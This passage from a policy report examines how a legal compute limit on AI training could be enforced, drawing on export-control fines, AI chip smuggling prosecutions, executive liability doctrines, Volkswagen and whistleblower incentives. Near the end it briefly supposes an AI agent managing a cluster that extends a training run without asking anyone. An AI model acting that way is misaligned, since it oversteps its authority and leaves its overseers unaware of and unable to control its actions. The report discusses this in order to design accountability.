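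BIS said Seagate's $300 million fine for supplying hard drives to Huawei was more than twice the company's net profit from the sales. The legal maximum was twice the value of the drives, or $2.2 billion, so the fine was about 14% of what the law allowed. AnandTech's *Seagate to Pay $300 Million Fine For Supplying Hard Drives to Huawei* reported that Seagate would pay in quarterly instalments of $15 million over five years. At an interest rate of 5%, those payments were worth about $264 million when the schedule began. BIS mentioned no penalty for any individual in its announcement, although someone senior must have approved the public decision to keep selling.

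Seagate's chief executive said the company had believed it was complying with the law. That may be true, because the new rule depended on whether particular factory equipment came from American technology. A compute threshold could lead to similar disputes if a developer openly trained a model and insisted that synthetic data doesn't count. BIS's profit-based measure would be harder to reuse, however. BIS could estimate Seagate's profit from sales that had already happened, but the profit from an illegal model may be years away, and a developer might value a lead over its rivals more than any reported income.

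### Cadence

Cadence Design Systems, a California company, makes software and hardware for designing chips. In February 2015 BIS put China's National University of Defense Technology, a military university, on the Entity List because it believed the university's supercomputers supported nuclear weapons work. Cadence's export control officer warned colleagues by email the same day that sales to the university would need a licence.

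According to the US Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, staff at Cadence's Chinese subsidiary used an alias for the university so they could keep selling to it. The head of sales in China told colleagues to write the alias in English and the university's real name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". Employees installed hardware on the campus and earned commissions on their sales. Cadence made at least 59 illegal exports before it ended the relationship in September 2020. It then let a closely connected company take over the contracts.

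On 28 July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy. Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and export risks, puts the unlawful sales at $45.3 million. Prosecutors doubled that to $90.6 million and took 20% off for partial cooperation, which left $72.5 million. Forfeiture of the $45.3 million brought the criminal total to the "nearly $118 million" in the announcement. BIS imposed a civil penalty of another $95 million. Each agency credited part of what Cadence paid the other, so the company owed $140.6 million in total, according to the Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025).

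Cadence received no credit for disclosure because it had not reported the sales to prosecutors. It lost part of its cooperation credit because it did not volunteer relevant messages or offer interviews with some employees in China. The charges named only the company. Employees in China had hidden the customer's identity from Cadence's compliance staff, but under the American rule the company was still liable for their actions. A developer could be convicted in the same way if its head of training hid the true compute count from its lawyers.

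### Delay and the ratio of penalty to sales

In a smaller case, the fixed maximum per violation determined the limit. In April 2026 BIS settled with a California manufacturer that had sold $400,088 worth of specialised brushes to two Chinese companies on the Entity List, according to KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026). The average sale was about $22,000, and twice that is far below the fixed maximum of $374,474, so the 18 violations allowed a penalty of up to $6.7 million. BIS set the penalty at $1.7 million and suspended it.

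| | Seagate | Cadence | Brush manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | Aug 2020 to Sept 2021 | Feb 2015 to Apr 2021 | May 2021 to May 2024 |
| Settlement or plea deal | Apr 2023 | July 2025 | Apr 2026 |
| Delay after first violation | 32 months | 125 months | 59 months |
| Delay after last violation | 19 months | 51 months | 23 months |
| Illegal sales | $1.1 billion | $45.3 million | $400,088 |
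| Penalty | $300 million | $140.6 million | $1.7 million, suspended |
| Penalty divided by sales | 0.27 | 3.1 | 4.2 if BIS ever collects it |

Seagate paid 27 cents in penalties for each dollar of illegal sales, and Cadence paid more than three dollars. For a $235 million training run, Seagate's ratio would give a penalty of $64 million and Cadence's about $730 million, so a developer could not use these cases to predict its penalty to within a factor of ten. Part of the gap comes from the criminal charge against Cadence, which brought forfeiture and a second fine, while Seagate's case was purely civil.

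Recent civil penalties have been closer to the maximum. In February 2026 BIS fined Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, $252 million for illegal exports to a company on the Entity List. David Peters, who runs enforcement at BIS, called the fine the statutory maximum, which implies sales of about $126 million. Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* reported that Peters still considered the Act's financial penalties insufficient.

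The delays would cause more trouble in AI than in hard drives. A 145-day training run would finish long before even the shortest of these investigations did. If better algorithms still halve the compute needed every nine months, then after Cadence's 51 months a developer could reproduce a 10^26 model with about 2×10^24 operations. The model would no longer matter by the time the penalty was imposed, which strengthens the case for stopping runs by injunction.

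### Prosecutions for smuggling AI chips

In the prosecutions for smuggling AI chips, by contrast, most of the defendants ran small trading companies, and they face prison. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) counts eleven people charged in four cases since November 2025, involving chips and servers worth about $974 million. That total mixes different measures, since one figure is money received and another includes shipments that agents stopped. The table adds an earlier California case.

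| Case | Charges became public | Value | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, California: Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang | August 2025 | Tens of millions of dollars | Possibly one sentence of a year and a day |
| Janford Realtor, Florida: four people | November 2025 | $3.89 million in payments | Charged |
| Operation Gatekeeper, Texas and New York: three people and a company | December 2025 | At least $160 million | One man and his company pleaded guilty; two men pleaded not guilty |
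| Supermicro, New York: three people | March 2026 | $510 million sent on to China | One guilty plea; co-founder's trial due in March 2027 |
| Earthmade Computer, California: Greg Lui | October 2026 | More than $300 million | Arrested and indicted |

Geng and Yang, both Chinese nationals, faced up to 20 years each when the US Department of Justice announced their arrest. In June 2026 a judge in the same federal district sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). The timing and place suggest that the defendant was one of the two. Either way, the sentence was about a twentieth of the maximum for one export offence. The extra day probably helped the defendant, because federal prisoners can earn time off for good conduct only on sentences longer than a year.

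The Florida case is the smallest by value, but it could be serious under a strict compute treaty. According to Dennis, a company named like an estate agency sent 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand, and agents stopped a shipment of 50 newer chips. In raw speed, 400 A100s equal about 126 H100s. That is nearly eight times the cluster size at which the MIRI draft treaty would require monitoring, and enough to pass its limit of 10^24 operations in under eight months.

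Operation Gatekeeper produced the quickest guilty plea. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and pleaded guilty in October 2025. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes falsified shipping papers and more than $50 million in payments from China. In a related scheme, workers in American warehouses allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN".

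Hsu faced up to ten years in prison for smuggling and agreed to cooperate in return for a possibly shorter sentence, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. The judge set sentencing for February 2026, although courts often postpone it until a cooperating defendant has testified. The two other men, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, pleaded not guilty.

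Prosecutors announced the Gatekeeper charges on the same day the government said it would allow sales to China of one of the chip models involved, as The Wire China pointed out. Relaxing a rule does not normally excuse people who broke it earlier, but a defence lawyer can ask a jury how dangerous the goods were if the government now permits their sale. A lawyer could make a similar argument in a training case if officials raised the compute threshold before the trial.

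The Supermicro case is the largest and the only one to reach the top of a major company. Prosecutors allege that Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a sales manager, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker, together sold $2.5 billion of servers to a company in Southeast Asia, which passed $510 million of them on to China. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 and will be sentenced in September 2027. Liaw denies the charges. The court moved his trial from November to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed a grand jury subpoena to the company, according to Patel (2026) in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*.

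In the Supermicro case, the conspirators allegedly used hair dryers to loosen the serial-number labels on real servers, then put the labels on dummies to deceive inspectors. An inspector who only checked serial numbers against a list would not have noticed. Counting chips would therefore be an unreliable way to enforce a compute limit unless inspectors also tested the machines, or at least opened some of them at random.

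In the newest case, the US Department of Justice announced a three-count indictment against Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). Lui allegedly used false paperwork and shipped servers through other countries. The alleged exports took place in 2023 and 2024, according to CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling of US$300 million* (2026), so the arrest came roughly two years after the last one.

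Prosecuting suspects abroad takes much longer. A Bulgarian named Dimitrov took part in a scheme that sent sensitive American chips, not AI chips, to Russia between 2014 and 2018. Prosecutors charged him in July 2020, but he did not reach an American court until his extradition in 2024. He pleaded guilty in November 2025, seven and a half years after the last shipment, and was sentenced to the 38 months he had already served, according to the US Department of Justice. His father and one of his alleged partners are still fugitives. An engineer who ran an illegal training job from a country without an extradition treaty might never face trial.

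In the AI chip cases, most of the companies that wanted the computing power were in China, where American police cannot arrest anyone, so prosecutors pursued suppliers and brokers. A national training law would apply to the developer itself, and a large developer with offices, staff and data centres would find it much harder to disappear than a trading company with a rented address.

### BIS's staff and budget

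BIS, which polices all US trade in sensitive civilian technology, had about $191 million and roughly 500 staff in the 2024 fiscal year to handle both licence applications and enforcement. Congress raised its annual budget to about $235 million for 2026, an amount that a leading AI developer spends on computing in a little over two days.

Outside reviewers have long considered this too little. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed out in 2025 that BIS had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. Three of the cases above involve goods that allegedly passed through Southeast Asia. One officer could have visited only a fraction of the warehouses and data centres there, and a visit does little good if the servers are dummies.

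BIS makes up for some of this with strong legal powers and help from other agencies. Its agents can demand records, detain goods, make arrests and set up fake companies for undercover work, and the FBI and customs investigators worked on several of the chip cases. A licensing agency for AI training would want most of these powers. It might manage with fewer people than BIS, because only a few companies can afford a run of 10^26 operations, but its staff would have to understand training logs, and it would have to compete for them with the companies it inspects. A threshold of 10^24 operations would bring in start-ups and universities, and the agency would need to be far larger.

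### Training at home is not an export

Even a well-funded BIS could not use its current powers against most unlicensed training. The Export Control Reform Act applies when goods, software or technology leave the United States, when they move between or within foreign countries, and when Americans provide certain services to foreign weapons or intelligence programmes. A company that trains a model in Ohio on chips it bought in California has not exported anything.

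BIS came closest to a compute threshold in January 2025, when it issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of some closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Weights are the numbers that make up a finished model. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule. Even under that rule, a developer could have trained a model of any size in the United States without permission, as long as it kept the weights there. Congress could pass a law applying the export penalties to domestic training. Senator Hawley's bill on AI ties with China would have used them for a narrower purpose.

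Renting out computing power is harder to classify. If a Chinese company pays to use chips in a Malaysian data centre, the chips stay in Malaysia and the company receives only the results. BIS has held since 2009 that providing computing capacity over the internet is not in itself an export. In May 2025 it warned that a provider may still need a licence if it knows that a customer based in China will use the capacity to train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A provider that asks customers little about their intended use is unlikely to have that knowledge.

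The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. The bill would let BIS require a licence when a foreign customer uses controlled chips over the internet. It will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless the Senate passes it first. The bill would not cover American customers, so it could stop a Chinese developer from renting chips for a large training run, but not an American developer.

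Companies can also buy chips inside the United States and supply computing from there. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation that found some Chinese-owned companies based in America had bought advanced chips and then leased or sold them to firms in Southeast Asia. The first purchase is domestic, so it needs no export licence. The legality of the later deals depends on where the chips go and who controls the customer. The Commerce Department has said it will require licences for shipments of advanced chips to five more countries, with an exception for some American-headquartered firms, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). This would close some hardware routes but would not restrict renting.

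### The violations nobody found

Investigators discovered all of these cases, and prosecutors or BIS chose to pursue them, so the record can't be used to estimate what share of violators get caught. Gregory Kehoe, the US Attorney in the Florida case, told reporters he would be "naive" to call it an isolated incident, according to FOX 13's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China*.

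Estimates of the whole trade are very uncertain, but they are much larger than the part that has been prosecuted. PC Gamer's *Alleged three-person smuggling operation accused of shifting tens of millions of dollars* cites a report that smugglers sent $1 billion of Nvidia chips to China in the three months after the Trump administration tightened its controls. That is more than the $974 million in Dennis's four cases, which cover several years of alleged conduct. Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

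The known cases are probably also atypical. Investigators are more likely to notice false customs papers, large payments from China or an estate agency buying AI chips than a careful smuggler with a real business. Seagate announced its intentions publicly. Prosecutors may also prefer cases with clear evidence of lying because they have to prove wilfulness, which would make violators look more brazen than they are.

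Detection rates for unlicensed training could be higher or lower than for export violations. A cluster of 20,000 chips is much easier to find than a crate of chips because it needs a large building and as much electricity as a small town. But finding the building doesn't reveal what the chips are doing. A developer with a lawful data centre could train an unlicensed model between its ordinary jobs, and customs inspections wouldn't detect it.

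## Prosecutions of executives and scientists

The American government punished Seagate and Cadence as companies and announced no charges against their executives, while most of the people facing prison over smuggled AI chips ran small trading firms. In a large company, one person often makes a decision, another carries it out and a third sees the figures, so a prosecutor may find that no one person knew enough to be guilty. Legislators have tried several ways to solve this problem.

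### The responsible corporate officer doctrine

One option is to make managers criminally liable for failing to prevent a violation, even if they knew nothing about it. American courts developed this rule in food and drug cases.

Joseph Dotterweich was president and general manager of Buffalo Pharmacal, which bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Prosecutors charged him and the company over two shipments of misbranded drugs and one of adulterated drugs. The jury could not reach a verdict on the company but convicted Dotterweich on all three counts, although there was no evidence that he knew of the shipments. The trial court fined him $500 a count and put him on probation for 60 days.

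In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Dotterweich's conviction by five votes to four. Justice Felix Frankfurter reasoned that a company can act only through people. He wrote that Congress had preferred to put the risk on those who could at least find out about the rules rather than on a public that could not protect itself. He also cited a House committee's complaint that some manufacturers had treated the old penalties as a "license fee for the conduct of an illegitimate business". Frankfurter refused to define which employees stood in a "responsible relation" to a violation and left that to prosecutors, judges and juries. In dissent, Justice Frank Murphy objected that guilt is personal and that the statute never mentioned corporate officers.

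In *United States v. Park* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule to a much larger company. John Park ran Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees and 874 shops. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in Acme's Philadelphia warehouse. The FDA found a similar infestation in Baltimore late in 1971 and wrote to him again, but its inspectors still found contaminated food there in March 1972. Park testified that he had assigned sanitation to "dependable subordinates" and did not think he could have done anything more constructive. The jury convicted him on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

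Six justices upheld the verdict. The 1970 letter gave Park reason to doubt his staff, because largely the same people handled sanitation in both cities. An officer can still avoid conviction by showing that he was "powerless" to prevent the violation.

Unlike Dotterweich and Park, Jack and Peter DeCoster went to prison. Jack owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with five million laying hens, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. In 2010 the company's eggs caused a salmonella outbreak that may have made 56,000 people ill. Inspectors found live rodents in the laying areas and, in one building, manure piled to the rafters. Employees had also bribed a federal inspector to release substandard eggs.

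Both men pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour as responsible corporate officers. Prosecutors accepted that neither had known the eggs were contaminated. The judge sentenced each of them to three months in prison, a year of supervised release and a $100,000 fine, according to the law firm Katten's *DeCoster Rehearing Denied*.

The DeCosters argued that the Constitution's guarantee of due process forbids prison without proof of a guilty mind. Two of the three appeals judges rejected this argument in the Eighth Circuit's *United States v. Austin DeCoster* (2016). Under earlier rulings, Congress can drop the requirement of a guilty mind from an offence that protects public health if the penalty is "relatively small" and a conviction does not gravely damage the person's reputation. The lead opinion held that three months in prison met this test, as would even the one-year maximum.

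But one of those two judges, Raymond Gruender, agreed only because he read the law as requiring negligence, and the DeCosters had been negligent. The third, Arlen Beam, would have thrown out the prison terms because he found no precedent for imprisonment without some measure of a guilty mind. Two of the three judges therefore had serious doubts about imprisoning a manager merely for holding a senior post. The full court declined to rehear the case, and in 2017 the Supreme Court declined to take it.

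Congress could use the responsible corporate officer doctrine to create a minor offence, with a maximum of one year in prison, for an officer who has authority over a training run and negligently fails to stop it passing the compute threshold without a licence. Courts would probably reject a much longer sentence on the same basis. The Eighth Circuit contrasted the DeCosters' misdemeanours with a 1985 case in which another appeals court held that a felony carrying up to two years was not a small penalty. The 20-year maximum in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act needs proof of at least recklessness, which the bill requires.

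Congress should also mention officers in the statute, as it did in the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act. That would answer Justice Murphy's objection. A defendant could still argue that an AI model on a company's own servers endangers the public less than infected eggs do, especially if the model has harmed nobody.

### Signed certifications

After accounting fraud brought down the energy company Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. Section 906 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify in writing that each periodic financial report complies with securities law and fairly presents the company's finances. An executive who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet these requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, and one who does so wilfully faces up to 20 years and $5 million.

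Prosecutors have rarely used section 906. At least two convictions came from the case of HealthSouth, an Alabama healthcare company that had inflated its earnings for years. Weston Smith and William Owens, both former finance chiefs, pleaded guilty in 2003 to false certification and other charges. Richard Scrushy, the first chief executive charged under the section, went to trial. Five former finance chiefs testified against him, but the jury acquitted him on every count in 2005. In 2009, in a civil case with a lower standard of proof, a judge ordered him to pay shareholders about $2.9 billion.

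The signature may still be useful despite the small number of convictions. Prosecutors who can prove a false certificate can usually also prove securities fraud, so they may not need section 906. Many chief executives now ask their subordinates to sign internal certificates before signing the public one themselves, which leaves a record of who reported what. But the Scrushy verdict shows that a signature doesn't prove what the signer knew.

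The California Legislature considered a similar rule for AI in 2024. The 5 June draft of SB 1047 would have required the developer of a covered model to certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that it was complying with the Act. The certificate, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior, would have had to describe the model's hazardous capabilities and assess the risk that the developer's safety protocol would be insufficient. A developer that wrongly claimed an exemption in good faith would have been protected if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped using the model until it complied.

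Perjury carries up to four years in prison in California. Legislators removed the perjury clause from SB 1047 in August 2024, a month before Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, so the clause led to no convictions.

Prosecutors would have struggled to convict anyone of perjury for misjudging how dangerous a model was, because they must show that the person did not believe the statement. A perjury charge would be better suited to a false certificate about training compute, because the officer would sign for a number that inspectors could recalculate from the logs.

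Annual certificates would be too infrequent, however, since a 145-day run could begin and end between two of them. Even monthly certificates could reveal a crossing only after it had happened. On the 20,000-chip cluster from the earlier example, the certificate for day 120 would show 8.3×10^25 operations and the one for day 150 would show 1.04×10^26, five days after the run had crossed the threshold. The officer should therefore also certify the planned total before the run begins and whenever the plan changes.

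### Named senior managers in Britain

Britain has tried to settle who is responsible at banks before anything goes wrong. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had been able to plead ignorance or hide behind collective decisions. Since 2016, banks have had to give regulators a written statement of each senior manager's responsibilities, and regulators have had to approve the people in the most important posts.

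Section 36 of the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013 makes it a crime for a senior manager to take a decision that causes a bank to fail, with a maximum sentence of seven years in prison. The prosecution must prove that the manager knew the decision might cause the failure, that the manager's conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected, and that the decision did cause the failure. There is no reported conviction, but few British banks have failed since the offence took effect, so prosecutors have had few chances to use it.

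Regulators have had more success with civil penalties. In 2023 one of them fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure that a supplier was ready for a 2018 project. The project moved TSB's customers to a new computer system, and many could not get into their accounts. TSB had already paid £48.65 million for the same failure. The regulator was able to penalise a technologist for a technical project without having to prove dishonesty, although his fine was less than 0.2% of the company's.

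The Online Safety Act 2023 uses a narrower version of the same idea. When Ofcom, the communications regulator, demands information from an online service, it can require the company to name a senior manager who is responsible for the reply. A manager who fails to take all reasonable steps to prevent offences such as giving false information or destroying evidence can go to prison for up to two years. This offence has no reported convictions either.

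For AI training, naming a responsible officer may be worth more than the criminal offence attached to it. A licence application could name one officer as responsible for the compute total, and that officer could not later say that the count was another department's job. Companies might choose a scapegoat with an impressive title and no power, so the law should require that the officer can stop the training run without anyone else's approval.

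### Volkswagen

The Volkswagen emissions scandal is the closest example of engineers cheating a technical limit. The company's software recognised when a diesel car was on a laboratory test bench and cut its nitrogen oxide emissions to the legal level, then let them rise again on the road. In spring 2014 researchers working for the International Council on Clean Transportation drove two Volkswagens on American roads and found that one emitted up to 35 times the limit. These outside measurements began to expose the fraud. An inspector of a training run could similarly compare the developer's logs with the electricity meter.

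Volkswagen's managers then spent more than a year misleading regulators. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CEO of Volkswagen AG Charged with Conspiracy and Wire Fraud* alleges that the chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, received a memo about the study in May 2014 and heard a full explanation at a meeting in July 2015. That August, an employee disobeyed his superiors and admitted to California's air regulator that the software existed. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 and paid a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion. Winterkorn denies responsibility.

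| Defendant | Role | Court and year | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Liang | Engineer | Detroit, 2017 | 40 months and $200,000 |
| Oliver Schmidt | Head of the US environment office | Detroit, 2017 | 84 months and $400,000 |
| Rupert Stadler | Chief executive of Audi | Munich, 2023 | 21 months, suspended, and €1.1 million |
| Jens Hadler | Head of diesel engine development | Braunschweig, 2025 | 54 months |
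| Hanno Jelden | Head of drive electronics | Braunschweig, 2025 | 31 months |
| Former department head | Manager | Braunschweig, 2025 | 22 months, suspended |
| Former development chief | Board member of the Volkswagen brand | Braunschweig, 2025 | 15 months, suspended |

The sentences depended more on the country than on rank. Schmidt received the longest sentence, although he learned of the software only in the summer of 2015 and misled regulators on management's instructions, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Senior Manager Sentenced to 84 Months in Prison*. DW reported that Liang cooperated with investigators and that prosecutors asked for no more than three years in prison and a $20,000 fine. The judge gave him a longer prison term and a $200,000 fine. Stadler, the highest-ranking executive convicted, according to Fortune's *4 former Volkswagen managers convicted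 in ‘dieselgate’ emissions-cheating scandal* (2025), served none of his sentence in prison.

American prosecutors had charged nine people by May 2018, but only Liang and Schmidt were in prison. Prosecutors believed that Winterkorn and five other defendants were in Germany. DW's *From VW to Assange* (2018) explains that Germany's constitution bars it from extraditing its citizens. The ban has exceptions for other EU countries and international courts, but not for the United States. Schmidt is also German, but the FBI arrested him in January 2017 as he was about to fly home from a holiday in Florida.

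In Germany, a Braunschweig court convicted four former Volkswagen managers of fraud in May 2025, nearly ten years after the scandal broke. Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025) linked Hadler's sentence to the sale of more than two million cars and Jelden's to nearly three million. According to Connor's *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal* (2025), prosecutors had asked for prison terms of two to four years and thought a suspended sentence appropriate for only one defendant. The court suspended two sentences and gave Hadler a longer one than prosecutors had requested.

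The trial took 175 days of hearings, and the verdict was still open to appeal. According to dpa-AFX's *Urteil zur Dieselaffäre* (2025), the presiding judge, Christian Schütz, said that many people in a very hierarchical company had each carried out part of the fraud. People other than the defendants had played key roles, and prosecutors had not charged all of them. Schütz also accused some witnesses of deliberately giving false or vague evidence because they had been involved themselves. Another 31 defendants were waiting for trial in four separate cases. The court had split off Winterkorn's case in 2021 because of his health, and at the time of the verdict it was unclear whether it would resume.

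The executives were also fairly well protected financially. In a 2021 settlement with Volkswagen, Winterkorn agreed to pay the company €11.2 million and Stadler €4.1 million, while liability insurers would pay €270 million, according to Insurance Journal's *Volkswagen Loses Top Court Case Over Diesel Deal With Ex-CEO* (2025). The two men's share was about 5% of the total. Germany's top civil court struck down the shareholders' approval of the insurance part because Volkswagen had not told them that the deal also released most other executives from liability. In October 2026 an appeals court in Celle declared the settlement with Stadler invalid too, according to ntv's *Gericht kippt VW-Vergleich mit Ex-Audi-Chef Stadler* (2026). A training law with personal fines should forbid employers and insurers from paying them.

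### He Jiankui

China's conviction of He Jiankui is the best-known case of a scientist going to prison for a prohibited experiment. He was a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born the following year.

Chinese health ministry rules from 2003 already barred this kind of editing in embryos meant for pregnancy, but set no criminal punishment. Prosecutors instead charged He and two colleagues with illegal medical practice, an offence that normally covers people who treat patients without being doctors. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court found that none of the three was a qualified doctor and that they had forged ethics documents. It sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000.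 One colleague received two years and the other a suspended 18-month sentence. The health authorities also banned them for life from working in assisted reproduction, a penalty similar to the industry bans in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

The charge applied only because the three men lacked medical qualifications. A licensed fertility doctor who did the same thing might not have faced it. China closed this gap in 2021 by making it a specific crime to implant gene-edited embryos, punishable by up to seven years in prison in the worst cases.

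A prosecutor with no statute suited to an illegal training run would have to improvise in the same way. The obvious substitute charges are fraud and false statements, but both require a lie. A developer that openly trained a model above the limit would be as hard to charge as the licensed doctor.

He Jiankui announced the births of the gene-edited babies himself and posted videos about them, which made his work easy to detect. Several American scientists had heard about the project beforehand, but none made it public. He left prison in 2022 and returned to research, still arguing for embryo editing.

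### Famous cases and ordinary practice

These defendants are not typical of executives who break rules. The DeCosters' eggs made thousands of people ill, Volkswagen deceived millions of customers, and He Jiankui's experiment caused an outcry around the world. An illegal training run might have no victims, at least at first, so prosecutors would feel less pressure to find someone to blame. The Seagate and Cadence settlements are probably a better guide to how a technology company's violation normally ends.

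We also cannot work out from such cases how often a guilty executive goes to prison. That would require a list of all violations, including those nobody discovered and those where prosecutors investigated the managers but dropped the matter. Even in the Volkswagen affair, a table of sentences leaves out the people whose cases prosecutors closed in return for payments. Schütz said his court would probably not have closed all of those cases.

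The cases are evidence of what is legally possible and where prosecutions stall. American courts have imprisoned managers without proof that they knew of a violation, but only for a few months. German prosecutors won convictions of the engineering managers but had not brought the chief executive's case to a verdict by 2025. AI prosecutions could also lead to short sentences and long delays in trying chief executives.

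### Who would answer for a training run

Responsibility for a large training run would be divided much as it was at Volkswagen. The table shows a typical arrangement, though this varies between developers.

| Role | What the person decides | What the person knows about the count | Power to stop the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | The budget, and whether to apply for a licence | Often only the planned total | Yes |
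| Head of pre-training | The length of the main run | The total for that run | Yes |
| Head of fine-tuning or synthetic data | The size of later or supporting work | Only that team's share | Only for that team |
| Cluster engineer | Which jobs run on which chips | Chip-hours for every job | Technically, but it could cost them their job |
| Cloud provider | Whether to rent out the chips | Chip-hours, but perhaps not their purpose | Yes |

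The amount of compute used is easier to establish than the facts in most corporate prosecutions, because anyone who can see the bills can multiply chips by hours. But the operations that count toward the legal total may be spread across several teams. In the earlier example of a main run of 9×10^25 operations and 2×10^25 of other work, each manager could truthfully say that their own team had stayed below 10^26. A prosecutor who had to prove knowledge might find that nobody had added the two figures.

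Giving a named officer the duty to keep the total would solve this. If the officer knowingly signed a false figure, the charge would be perjury. If the officer never added up the figures, a negligence offence like the one in the DeCoster case would apply, with its lower maximum sentence. The officer would also be responsible if an AI agent managing the cluster extended a run without asking anyone. No employee would have known about the extension, so nobody could be convicted of an offence that required knowledge.

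The chief executive should not escape prosecution so easily. A head of lab who set a capability target that no licensed run could reach would have created much of the pressure to cheat. When the trial judge in the DeCoster case sentenced the two men, he similarly concluded that employees may even have felt pressure to disregard the rules. For the most serious offence, a prosecutor would still need evidence that the executive ordered or knowingly approved the run. Emails and cooperating subordinates are the most likely sources.

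### Junior staff

Of the people listed in the table, the cluster engineer has the best information and the least power. An ordinary criminal offence would cover an engineer who knowingly started an illegal run, even if a manager ordered it. The responsible corporate officer doctrine is more lenient toward junior staff because it applies only to people with the authority to prevent a violation.

Prosecutors often start with subordinates because they need witnesses against the people above them, as they seem to be doing in the Supermicro chip-smuggling case. But Liang cooperated and still went to prison for longer than prosecutors had requested. The former department head in Braunschweig was the first Volkswagen employee to admit the fraud to American authorities, and his suspended sentence was seven months longer than the board member's. An engineer who read about these cases might well decide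 to keep quiet, so prosecutors may not be able to rely on subordinates to cooperate.

A training law could remove some of this risk by granting immunity to the first employee who reports an illegal run, unless that person planned it. American antitrust prosecutors already have a similar policy for individuals who report a cartel before the government knows about it.

The law should also protect people who refuse to take part. Under American nuclear law, an employer may not dismiss a worker for refusing to do something illegal if the worker has told the employer why it is illegal. The same rule would let an engineer object to extending a training run without losing their job. It would matter most to foreign engineers on American work visas, who usually have only 60 days to find another employer after being dismissed.

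### Whistleblower protection and rewards

The June 2024 draft of SB 1047 would have protected more people than SB 53, the law California passed. According to the California Legislature's text, the draft covered ordinary employees, corporate officers, and contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on hazardous capabilities. Developers would also have had to provide an anonymous internal channel for complaints and give the person who complained at least one update a month. SB 53's narrower protections would leave out most cluster engineers.

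Legal protection does not always stop retaliation. In 2016 the chief executive of Barclays, Jes Staley, tried to find out who had written anonymous letters criticising a man he had hired. Two British regulators fined him £642,430 in 2018, and he kept his job. OpenAI had exit agreements under which departing employees could lose valuable shares if they criticised the company. It dropped them in 2024 after a public outcry. A training law could void any such agreement when an employee reports an illegal run.

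Rewards may persuade people to report violations when protection from retaliation alone would not. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. The American road safety regulator has a similar scheme. Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer at Hyundai, reported in 2016 that the company was handling engine defects improperly, and Hyundai dismissed him. Five years later the regulator awarded him more than $24 million.

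If a developer paid a fine of $470 million for a 10^26-operation run, an award at the Commission's rates would be between $47 million and $141 million. That would give even a senior engineer with a large shareholding in the developer reason to consider reporting the run. But the engineer might have to live without a salary for five years before receiving the award, so the agency should be able to pay part of it early.

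Paying whistleblowers a share of the fine also encourages them to delay reporting. If an engineer reported the plan on day 10, a judge might be able to stop the run before it crossed the threshold, and both the fine and the award would be small or zero. The engineer would earn far more by waiting until day 146. The award should instead depend on the cost of the planned run and shrink as the run proceeds. For instance, an agency could offer 10% of the planned compute cost, or $23.5 million for a $235 million run, to someone who reports it before training starts, and half as much if they report it after the run has crossed the threshold.

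## Theory and measurement of whether penalties deter firms

Rewards for whistleblowers make it more likely that officials will hear about an illegal training run. Economists who study crime give that likelihood as much weight as the size of the penalty, because a company deciding whether to break the law has to consider both.

### Becker's condition

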